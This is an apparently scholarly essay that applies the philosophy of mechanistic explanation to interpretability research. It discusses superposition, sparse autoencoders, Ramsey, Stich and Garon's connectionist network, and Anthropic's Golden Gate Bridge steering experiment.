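# Whether superposed features are parts of a neural network's mechanism or signs of an integrated computation

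## What makes something a part of a mechanism, and what superposition is

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number in a layer is the activation of one artificial neuron. Some neurons are easy to interpret, such as those in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. Many others, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things. One leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call these properties features and estimate their directions with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

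Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain trained networks by their inner workings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that a core working assumption of the field is that features are the fundamental components of a network. If so, a network with ten thousand features has ten thousand parts, which an engineer could hope to examine or adjust one at a time. But a network might contain features that anyone can read out of it even though its computation does not divide into parts that match those features. Similarly, a mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its sound, although the sound is not a part of the engine.

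### Mechanisms and their parts

Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers of science called the new mechanists has worked on the old question of what counts as a part. They hold that explaining something in biology usually means describing the mechanism behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* names Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) as the earliest clear statement of this view. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they produce regular changes, while Bechtel and others prefer the terms "parts" and "operations". Franklin-Hall, a critic of the programme, finds in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) that the definitions differ more in language than in content. They all involve a phenomenon (what the mechanism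 as a whole does), parts, operations (what the parts do), and an organization that ties the operations together.

Fermentation in yeast, one of Bechtel and Richardson's own cases, has all of these. The phenomenon is that yeast turns glucose into alcohol and carbon dioxide. The parts are about a dozen enzymes. Each enzyme's operation is to speed up one chemical reaction, whose product is the raw material of the next. The organization is the order of the reactions, plus a link between two of them. A reaction halfway along the chain uses up a helper molecule, the coenzyme NAD⁺, and the last reaction, which makes the alcohol, restores it. If the last reaction is blocked, the cell soon runs out of NAD⁺ and the halfway reaction stops too.

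Finding a mechanism's parts and finding its operations are separate tasks. A chemist can purify a protein from yeast without knowing what it does, or infer that some step turns acetaldehyde into alcohol long before anyone isolates the enzyme responsible. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies the framework to deep learning and distinguishes structural decomposition, which identifies parts, from functional decomposition, which identifies operations. Localization then assigns operations to parts.

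This account doesn't require a part to be compact. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, allow the components of a neural network to include distributed representations, which are patterns spread over many neurons. A feature direction could therefore be a part. But Williams and colleagues point out that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network, such as a direction, and sometimes means the property in the world that the direction stands for, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content, and only the vehicle can be a part of the mechanism.

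### Three tests

Carl Craver, one of the new mechanists, proposed the best-known test of whether a component matters to a mechanism. Write S for the whole system and X for the candidate. X is relevant to S's behaviour when all of the following hold:

1. X is a part of S.
2. Some intervention on X's activity changes S's behaviour.
3. Some intervention on S's behaviour changes X's activity.

This is the test of **mutual manipulability**. Enolase, a yeast enzyme, passes it. Poisoning enolase with fluoride slows fermentation, and starting fermentation by feeding sugar to starved yeast activates enolase. Craver and Bechtel, in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, add that an effect of the whole on a part combines a causal relation with a part-whole relation, since enolase's activity is part of fermentation.

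The requirement that X be a part matters more than it seems to, because without it the temperature of the flask would also pass Craver's test. Warming the flask makes the yeast ferment faster, and speeding up fermentation, say by adding sugar, warms the flask because the reactions give off heat. Nobody lists the temperature among the parts of the mechanism, but two-way manipulation cannot exclude it. Only the requirement of parthood can, and the test takes parthood as given.

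This is harmless for an enzyme, because independent evidence places the enzyme inside the cell and distinguishes it from its neighbours. But whether a direction in activation space is a part at all is what is in dispute. A space of two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, all equally "inside" the network, and a large enough push along almost any of them will change the output somehow. Philosophers have other objections to mutual manipulability, mostly about whether anyone can intervene on a whole without intervening directly on its parts, but for superposed features the lack of a criterion for parthood is the more basic problem. The new mechanists have not supplied a general criterion. Franklin-Hall argues that their principles about parts, like those about causation and explanatory level, have yet to be worked out. The formal theory of parts and wholes offers little help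 either. *Parts and wholes*, a discussion of levels in neuroscience, notes that the theory was not designed to describe the levels that the sciences deal with.

Two further tests therefore have to carry the question of parthood.

**Robustness** is the detection of the same thing by several methods that do not share their sources of error. The idea owes most to the philosopher William Wimsatt, who in *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994) made it a criterion for what is real, and Craver includes it among his marks of a real component. Biochemists believe the enzyme enolase exists because they can purify it, poison it, and find mutants that lack a working gene for it. A purified sample may be contaminated and a poison may act on another enzyme, but such different errors are unlikely to all point to the same protein. If only one method detects a thing, the thing may be a product of that method.

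**Localizable activity** means that one can assign an operation to a definite component of the system. Bechtel and Richardson note that the component need not occupy one connected region of space. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, adds that it need not be dedicated to one function, because several processes can use the same subtask. For example, the enzyme at the start of the fermentation chain also serves other pathways that begin with glucose. However, Ylikoski writes that localization does require the component's own function to be intelligible in isolation.

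An operation can still be localized to a component that several processes share. The shared enzyme, for example, performs one operation that several processes use. Localization is harder when a neuron's single output depends on several features together, so that changing what the neuron does for one feature always changes what it does for the others. This is an *integrated operation*.

### How localization succeeds and fails

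Bechtel and Richardson treat the search for parts as a working assumption that may fail. The sequence of outcomes they describe usually begins with *simple localization*, which attributes the whole phenomenon to a single component. When Eduard Buchner found in 1897 that a cell-free juice pressed from yeast still fermented sugar, he attributed fermentation to a single enzyme, zymase. Even when correct, such a claim explains little because, as Ylikoski points out, it identifies what produces the effect but not how.

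The usual next step is *complex localization*, in which several components, each with a subtask, are arranged in a line. Biochemists replaced zymase with a chain of reactions. *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes the same step in research on language. Paul Broca assigned articulate speech to one area of the frontal cortex in 1861, and in 1874 Carl Wernicke divided language into several tasks and placed them in different areas.

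When researchers then find feedback, their linear model becomes a model of an *integrated system*. In fermentation, a late reaction controls an earlier one through the supply of the coenzyme NAD⁺, so researchers can't tell how fast the earlier enzyme works by studying that enzyme alone. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, the organization of the system helps determine what its constituents do.

This sequence is based on Herbert Simon's idea of a *nearly decomposable* system, in which each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Loosely, interactions within subsystems matter much more than interactions between them. Wimsatt suggested measuring the ratio between the two kinds of interaction, and Bechtel and Richardson read this ratio as an estimate of the error to expect from studying the subsystems one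 at a time.

An example they take from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows how much this matters. Suppose one wants to predict a population's genetic make-up from that of the previous generation, for ten genes that each come in two variants. If the genes pass to offspring independently, it is enough to track the frequency of each variant, which is at most twenty numbers. If the genes are linked, one has to track the frequency of all 1,024 combinations, and each added gene doubles that number.

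Simon also argued that complex systems in nature should tend to be nearly decomposable, because evolution can build them faster out of stable subassemblies. Bechtel and Richardson are not convinced. They cite Wimsatt and Richard Levins for the counterargument that parts that evolve together specialize and come to depend on each other. Simon's argument looks even weaker for neural networks, because the standard training method adjusts all the weights (the strengths of the connections) together from the start and has no stage that combines finished subassemblies. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case whether a trained network is nearly decomposable.

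"Integrated" can mean two different things that are easily confused. The first is interdependence among parts. In fermentation, the parts depend on each other, but they remain identifiable and each has its job. Bechtel says that the components of integrated systems in general "still carry out specific tasks", but in a highly interactive way. His example is the macaque visual system. The model he cites has 32 brain regions with roughly 300 sets of connections between them, about a third of all those possible, yet different regions deal with colour, shape and movement.

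The other meaning is that there is no division of labour, so one cannot say which component performs which subtask, however generously one defines the components. *Discovering Complexity* covers the two cases in separate parts. The chapter "Integrated Mechanisms" is in the part on elaborating mechanisms, and interconnected networks come later, in a part on "emergent" mechanism. The opening chapters distinguish the cases less clearly. They describe integrated systems as minimally decomposable, but at one point say that mutual dependence may wholly blur the distinction among components, which sounds like the claim that there is no division of labour. Bechtel's later paper is clearer.

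This difference determines what evidence of integration would show. If features in a network depend on each other the way enzymes do, they can still be parts. If the network's operations are integrated in the stronger sense, the network may have readable features but no separate operations for them to take part in. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. They conclude that philosophers must either stretch the idea of mechanistic explanation to cover such cases or admit counterexamples to it. So a network without localizable operations could still have an explanation, though whether to call it mechanistic would be a further question.

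*Decomposing complexity*, a later study of biochemical pathways, argues that Bechtel and Richardson overstate the consequences of feedback and nonlinearity, and that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in pathways. It recommends asking instead how far the local causal laws in a pathway depend on context. This question is also useful for neural networks, where a neuron obeys a definite local law but its contribution to any one feature may depend on which other features are active.

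Williams and colleagues doubt the question itself, because they deny that a network must have one true decomposition. They would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is a reasonable correction to talk of "the" true features. But the tests still matter, because a decomposition that changes with the method, or whose pieces cannot be altered separately, will serve most purposes badly, including practical ones.

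### What superposition is

Suppose a layer has m neurons and the network encodes d features, with d larger than m. Write the feature values as a list f = (f₁, …, f_d). Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is itself a list of m numbers. The activations of the layer are then the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, or in short, h = Wf.

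At most m directions can be at right angles to each other in a space of m dimensions, so if there are more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the inner product, which for directions of length one is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point more than 90 degrees apart. Overlap causes *interference*, which means that reading the activations along one feature's direction also picks up some of the other features.

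The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions. Their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −½, and feature values are zero or positive. Reading a feature means taking the inner product of h with the feature's direction, then applying a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
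|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (3, 1, 0) | (2½, −½, −2) | (2½, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If only one feature is active, whatever its strength, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so recovery is exact. If two are equally active, the reading shows the right two at half their strength. If one is more than twice as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as zero. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active. No method can tell these last two cases apart, because their activations are identical.

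Whether the features in the two middle rows can be recovered depends on the decoder. The only ambiguity is that adding the same amount to all three features leaves h unchanged. A better decoder could therefore recover every pattern in which at least one feature is zero, including the two middle rows, where the ReLU fails. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes the decoder in its definition of superposition. It counts a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance. The tolerance applies to error averaged over the inputs that actually occur, so the features can still meet this definition despite the collision in the last row, as long as it is rare.

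A smaller example from the same survey shows how much rarity and the choice of decoder matter. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-off features, each of which is on independently with probability p. A decoder with a ReLU interprets positive h as f₁ and negative h as f₂, and fails only when both are on. It leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which is about one per cent for p = 0.01. The best linear decoder leaves half the variance unexplained no matter how rare the features are, so someone who tried only linear readouts would underestimate how well the network represents each feature.

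Superposition is also different from rotation. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents two features at right angles, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. This is not superposition under Shi and colleagues' definition. Neurons with several unrelated meanings (*polysemantic* neurons) are therefore weak evidence of superposition on their own.

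Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, using the same weight matrix W for both steps and a ReLU at the end. When there were five features and two dimensions, and the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly zero, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. An otherwise identical network without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron, but they warn that it is very unclear how far the toy results generalize.

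Features would be good candidates for parts on the simulation picture, and Simon's ratio helps show when that picture might hold. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps between a feature and all the others must add up to at least (d − m)/m on average. In the example with three directions, the bound is ½, and the arrangement at 120 degrees meets it exactly. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, any two directions can be almost perpendicular, with an inner product of around 0.03, but the squared overlaps of each feature still add up to about 9. If every feature were active, the interference would swamp the signal. If each is active one time in a thousand, the typical interference falls to roughly a tenth of the strength of a fully active feature. This rough calculation assumes that features switch on independently and that their overlaps are as likely to be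 positive as negative. So the *storage* of features can be nearly decomposable, provided that few are active at once.

A network can also use shared neurons when the next layer computes something new from the stored features. This is called computation in superposition, and the arithmetic of storage does not apply to it.

### Sparse autoencoders, ablation and steering

The experimenter can look up W in a toy model, but in a trained language model nobody knows the features or their directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to estimate them.

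The researcher runs the model on a large body of text and records the activations h at one layer. The SAE is a second, much smaller network that trains on these records. Its encoder computes a long list z = ReLU(Ah + b), with many more entries than h has, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Training adjusts A, b, D and c so as to keep two quantities low at once: the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² and a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of z. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Either way, the result is a dictionary that rebuilds each h from a few active entries. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the matching column of D is its direction. (Experimenters usually hold these columns to a fixed length. Otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D.)

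Training uses no labels. A researcher names a latent afterwards, typically by reading the passages on which it is most active. A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature and may not match any feature. In the basic method, the training objective rewards only sparse reconstruction of h, whether or not the model's later layers use the directions that make the reconstruction sparse.

Researchers test whether it does by intervening on the latent. *Ablation* removes the latent's contribution. If latent i has value zᵢ and direction dᵢ, researchers replace h with h − zᵢdᵢ and run the rest of the model. *Steering* adds a multiple of dᵢ to h, or holds the latent at a chosen value v by adding (v − zᵢ)dᵢ. Biologists use closely related methods. Bechtel and Richardson distinguish inhibitory studies, in which the experimenter damages or blocks a component and looks for a deficit, from excitatory ones,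 such as electrical stimulation of the cortex.

They also explain why each can mislead. They illustrate a misread deficit with an example from the psychologist Richard Gregory. Removing a certain resistor makes a radio hum, but it would be silly to conclude that the resistor is a hum-suppressor. Similarly, if stimulating a component increases some behaviour, that does not show that the component normally produces it, and the experiment may have put the system into a state it never enters by itself. They advise combining several techniques and asking what the component contributes when everything is working normally.

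Superposition also makes steering experiments harder to interpret. In the example of three directions at 120 degrees, if the second feature is active at strength 1, steering the first up by 2 lowers the reading of the second from 1 to 0. The overlaps are smaller in a space with many dimensions, but a strong push along one direction still shifts the readings of every feature that overlaps with it. An experimenter who sees the output change therefore cannot assume that the change came through the intended feature.

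### Readable, identified, used

Much confusion about features comes from mistaking one kind of evidence for another. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and three of them matter most for deciding whether features are parts of a mechanism.

The weakest of the three is that the feature's value can be *read*, meaning that some decoder of a stated kind can recover it from the activations to within a tolerance. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, can establish this for a property the researcher has named beforehand. We can't tell from this alone whether the feature is a part of the mechanism, as the example of the mechanic listening to the engine shows.

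A feature can be readable even if its direction can't be *identified* from the activations alone, up to sign and scale. Suppose two features at right angles both vary along bell curves of the same width. The activations then form a round cloud, and no analysis of the cloud can distinguish the original pair of directions from any other pair at right angles, even though anyone who knew the original pair could read both values perfectly. Sparse features instead produce a cloud with spikes along the feature directions, which an SAE can try to find. Good scores don't prove that it has found them. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

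The strongest of the three claims is that the network *uses* the feature, so that ablating or steering it changes behaviour through the pathway given in the explanation. Identifying a feature does not show that the network uses it, since a network may carry a direction that no later layer responds to. The network can also use a feature without reading it accurately, because a later layer can respond to the feature without reconstructing its value to whatever tolerance a researcher chose.

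Robustness mainly helps establish that a feature has been identified, and mutual manipulability that the network uses it. Establishing both would not show that the feature's activity is localizable. Someone could read a feature, identify its direction and show by steering that the output depends on it, and still not know whether a definite set of neurons performs the operation on that feature, or whether the same neurons perform it jointly for many other features that cannot be altered separately.

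## An early network whose stored facts shared all their weights

Philosophers were debating whether a neural network's contents can be separated long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. The best-known argument that they may not be separable comes from Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990). In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, they trained a network of 21 units to judge sentences such as "Dogs have fur" true or false, then argued that no part of it stood for any one of those sentences.

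### The network

Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, as is usual, there are 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, an adjustable constant, which brings the total to 73 numbers. Each input is a sentence encoded as 16 zeros and ones. The first eight digits encode the animal (dogs are 11000011, cats 11001100 and fish 11110000) and the last eight the predicate. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". The table shows all sixteen training sentences, with a dash for each combination left out of training.

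| Predicate | Code | Units on | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | true | – | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | true | true | false |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | – | false | true |

Ramsey and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation, the standard method, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers to two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

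They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". They found many differences between its weights and Network A's, but no systematic match between these differences and the added sentence.

### The argument

They argued against the everyday idea that beliefs are separate states, each with its own effects. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show that the butler's alibi is a lie. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we ordinarily assume that he used the first belief, the second, or both, and that there is a fact about which he used. Older computer models of memory fit this assumption because they gave each proposition its own node, which a programmer could delete without changing the rest.

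The argument against finding anything similar in Network A goes like this:

1. Many weights, biases and hidden units take part in each judgement, and any one of them helps to encode many propositions.
2. So no distinct state or part of the network represents any particular proposition.
3. So it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition caused a given output.
4. Common sense presupposes that such questions usually have answers.
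5. So if human memory works like Network A, beliefs as common sense conceives them do not exist.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only this conditional and took no position on whether human memory works that way. Only the first three steps matter for the question of parts.

They had in mind the kind of storage that the philosopher Tim van Gelder called superposed. Connectionists, the researchers who modelled the mind with such networks, usually called a representation distributed if each item is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many items. Van Gelder (1991), in *What is the "D" in "PDP"?*, objected that a pocket calculator meets this definition, since it stores each number as a pattern of bits and reuses the bits for other numbers. His thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), instead made superposition the essence of distribution, meaning that the same resources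 represent several contents at once. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that superposition comes in degrees because a system need not use all its resources for every item.

Van Gelder applied the idea of superposition to patterns of both activity and connection weights. The propositions in Network A are superposed in the weights, which persist when the network is idle, whereas the features that sparse autoencoders are used to find are superposed in the activations.

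### How much do the propositions share?

Readers can check the first step of the argument against the published codes. When an input unit is at zero, its weights have no effect on the judgement. "Dogs have fur" activates eight of the sixteen input units, so half of the 64 weights into the hidden layer have no effect. Only 17 of the 73 numbers take part in all sixteen judgements. Eight take part in none, because the ninth and tenth input units are off in every training sentence.

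Those two units are on in "Fish have eggs", whose predicate has the code 11001000. Someone could therefore have added the seventeenth proposition to Network A by hand, setting the four weights from the ninth unit so that the hidden units respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have fins". The output would then be above 0.9, and the other sixteen answers would stay the same. A different setting of those four weights would make the network classify the new sentence as false. The widespread differences between Networks A and B thus resulted from retraining and were not needed to store one more proposition.

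The first sixteen propositions are more entangled, since every input unit they use serves several of them. But the codes contain a regularity that Ramsey and colleagues do not mention, so one rule gives all sixteen answers. For a dog or a cat, the answer is "true" if at least four predicate units are on, and for a fish, it is "true" if only two are.

Two hidden units are enough to apply this rule. The first switches on if the animal is a fish or the count is at least four. The second switches on only if both are true. The output is "true" when the first is on and the second is off. Nobody can tell from the codes whether training found this solution, although the network's answers to the two unseen sentences are consistent with it.

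A network that worked this way would have no separate state for each proposition, as step 2 says, but it would still have separate states. Disabling the second hidden unit would turn "Fish have legs" and "Fish have fleas" from false to true without changing the other fourteen answers. So the lack of one state per proposition may only mean that propositions are the wrong units to look for.

Experiments on another small network support the same conclusion. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, according to LibreTexts, then worked out what each hidden unit did and removed one unit at a time. Removing a unit with a more local function caused more severe and more specific damage. A network's contents can therefore be separable even if it was trained by a learning algorithm, and one has to look inside the network to find out whether they are.

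### The replies

Ramsey and colleagues anticipated some of this. They conceded that their network might contain a covert encoding with a separate state for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critics.

Several critics, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested looking at the hidden activations. When "Dogs have fur" goes in, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (apparently percentages). Each sentence produces its own point in this four-dimensional space, which could count as the sentence's encoding. Ramsey and colleagues answered that activations are too short-lived to be beliefs. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time.

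Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. The answer this time was that the dispositions are inseparable. While the network processes one sentence, there is no difference between its disposition towards a second sentence playing a role and playing none. This answer is better than the first because it concerns causal roles and doesn't depend on how long beliefs last.

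In *Dealing in Futures*, Andy Clark accepted that research on the brain and on computation will bring in quite different representational resources for understanding the mind, but denied that this counts against everyday psychology.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objected to the move from step 2 to step 3, which works only if a representation must be a discrete structure to have effects. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that, and connectionists treat distributed representations as causes. Egan adds that something can have a distinct role at one level of description without being a distinct structure at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says has no biochemical characterization. But biochemists had by then traced the disease to a discrete cause, a single changed base in the gene for one of haemoglobin's protein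 chains. Her logical point still holds, but it gives little help to someone looking for parts, because it shows that a distributed state could have its own effects and leaves open whether any given one does.

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel tried to supply a real case by building, in Egan's description, a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Any such demonstration works only if the elements that one can change separately are also the shared ones. The hand-made addition of "Fish have eggs" doesn't meet this condition. It leaves the other propositions alone because the four altered weights serve none of them, so the new proposition isn't superposed with anything in those weights. To refute step 3, one would need a case in which the contents share their resources and still have separable effects.

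### What recovered features change

Sparse autoencoders in effect search for the covert encoding that Ramsey and colleagues admitted might exist. They also weaken the objection that a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. One pattern can carry several features, each of which can be active on one occasion and inactive on another. If ablating an active feature changes the output, it is meaningful to ask whether that feature played a causal role, even though it shares all its neurons with others.

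Some still argue that distribution rules this out. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, considers a strong version of the thesis, on which every weight helps to represent every content and only the whole network can be said to represent any of them. Duede compares this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves, and where a change to any part of the signal affects the whole transform. But the comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because an engineer can recover each wave exactly and remove it without disturbing the rest, even though every wave is spread over the whole signal.

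Network A illustrates, however, that features are not stored propositions. Each hidden unit adds a contribution from the animal to a contribution from the predicate before applying its nonlinear function. "Dogs" therefore corresponds to one direction in the space of these sums and "fur" to another, and ten such directions share four dimensions. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition, though a network can mix the two. Someone who recovered the ten directions could tell which sentence the network was processing, but would still not know how the weights store the fact that dogs have fur.

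Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether features threaten a different kind of holism, the view that words mean what they do because of their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. On the version Grindrod defends, two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, and its position doesn't matter in itself.

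On a rival account, "king" may be a combination of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and it is close to "queen" only because the two words share features. This seems to follow if a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations by adding up features, since the activations would then appear to be made of them. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable between words, but no column would be a piece of meaning. Similarly, features that add up to a network's activations may not be parts of its mechanism.

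Grindrod then looks at actual features. When a very small language model processes the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, only four latents contribute noticeably. The most active by far responds to "grow" and its inflections, so the supposed analysis mostly repeats the word. A random sample of latents from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, includes ones for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and a keyword in computer code, which don't look like the basic ingredients of meaning. Some dictionaries have as many as 34 million latents, far more than there are words to analyse.

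Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items on a par with words and can join them in one network of similarities. Holism about meaning therefore stands, provided that the features are countable. They must be countable because a network of relations needs separate nodes, and there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod supports this condition with the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. This is the weakest step, since intuitions about meaning are poor evidence of which directions a model uses. The case against features as ingredients is stronger, although it relies on a few examples and on labels written by other language models.

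This debate and the one about Network A concern different claims, and a third claim is different again:

- **Holism about stored content** says that no separate state of the network encodes any one item.
- **Holism about meaning** says that an item has its content only because of its relations to other items.
- **Holism about operations** says that the network processes its items by integrated operations, which nobody can change for one item alone.

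Whether representations share storage is a separate question from whether their meanings depend on one another. The older models of memory gave each proposition its own node, but a node for "dog" might mean *dog* only because of its links to other nodes. A hologram, by contrast, can store several pictures across the whole of one plate, and what each picture shows does not depend on the others.

The recovery of features partly answers the first kind of holism. If the features are real, the contents of a network's current activations have separate encodings, even where those encodings overlap. This does not show that facts stored in the weights are encoded separately, because a sparse autoencoder decomposes activations, not the weights. If Grindrod is right, holism about meaning is compatible with recovered features.

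This does not affect holism about operations. In the two-unit solution for Network A, anyone can read from the input whether the animal is a fish and how many predicate units are on, but neither fact shows that a single hidden unit responds only to the two together. That operation is still easy to localize because the unit, unlike many neurons in modern networks, does nothing else.

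## The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the test of mutual manipulability

Network A is small enough to check by hand, but a commercial language model is too large for that, so to learn what one of its latents contributes, researchers have to change the latent and see what happens. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released in March 2024.

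### Finding the latent and turning it up

Anthropic's researchers had already extracted interpretable latents from a single-layer network and wanted to know whether the method would work on a model that people used. They recorded Claude's activations halfway through its layers and trained three sparse autoencoders on them, the largest with about 34 million latents. Only about 12 million of these were ever active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

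Twelve million latents are too many to read through, so the researchers searched with short prompts. They gave the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which latents were most active on the last word. The top latent's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge. The next most active latents were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

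They then set the bridge latent, at every token, to ten times its highest value in the autoencoder's training data. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic put a steered model online for 24 hours. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of the demonstration, describes the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

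### Evidence for each half of the test

There is evidence that what the model is doing affects the bridge latent (the top-down half of the test) and that the latent affects what the model does (the bottom-up half). To test the top-down half, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge latent was the most active on average in each case. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text, so it does not merely detect an English phrase. The steering experiment is evidence for the bottom-up half.

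The top-down evidence for some other latents is better controlled, because the researchers changed only one thing in the input. One latent responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a short Python function and to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. Another responded to a function's name when the function added two numbers, but not when it multiplied them.

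| Latent | What activates it | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | Text in many languages, photographs | 10 times its maximum | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Code error | Bugs in several programming languages | 3 times its maximum, on correct code | The model invents an error message |
| Code error | As above | −5 times its maximum, on faulty code | The model gives the output the code would have had without the bug |
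| Addition | Functions that add | 5 times its maximum, on a function that multiplies 1 by 2 | The model answers 3 |

These effects are impressive because the researchers had named the latents only from the inputs that activate them, and a latent that responds to addition might not make the model add.

### Whether the two halves match

A latent can pass both halves of the test even if it has no effect in ordinary use. Suppose the later layers respond to a latent's value z by computing ReLU(z − 3), where z is measured in multiples of the latent's usual maximum. Text about the bridge moves z between 0 and 1, so the top-down half holds. Fixing z at 10 produces a response of 7, so the bottom-up half holds too. But ordinary text never takes z above 1, so the later layers' response to the latent is always zero in ordinary use.

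Templeton and colleagues typically had to push latents outside their observed range to get interesting results. They experimented mostly with values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum, and at around 100 times the model usually broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because a latent is normally active together with several related ones, whereas the experimenter changes only one. If so, the group may be what affects the output in ordinary use, and it would be a better candidate for a part of the mechanism than any single latent.

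An experiment that matches the two halves of the test would set a latent to zero while the model processes the inputs that activate it. Templeton and colleagues did this with the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento". They ablated every active latent, one token at a time, and measured the effect on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. With a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

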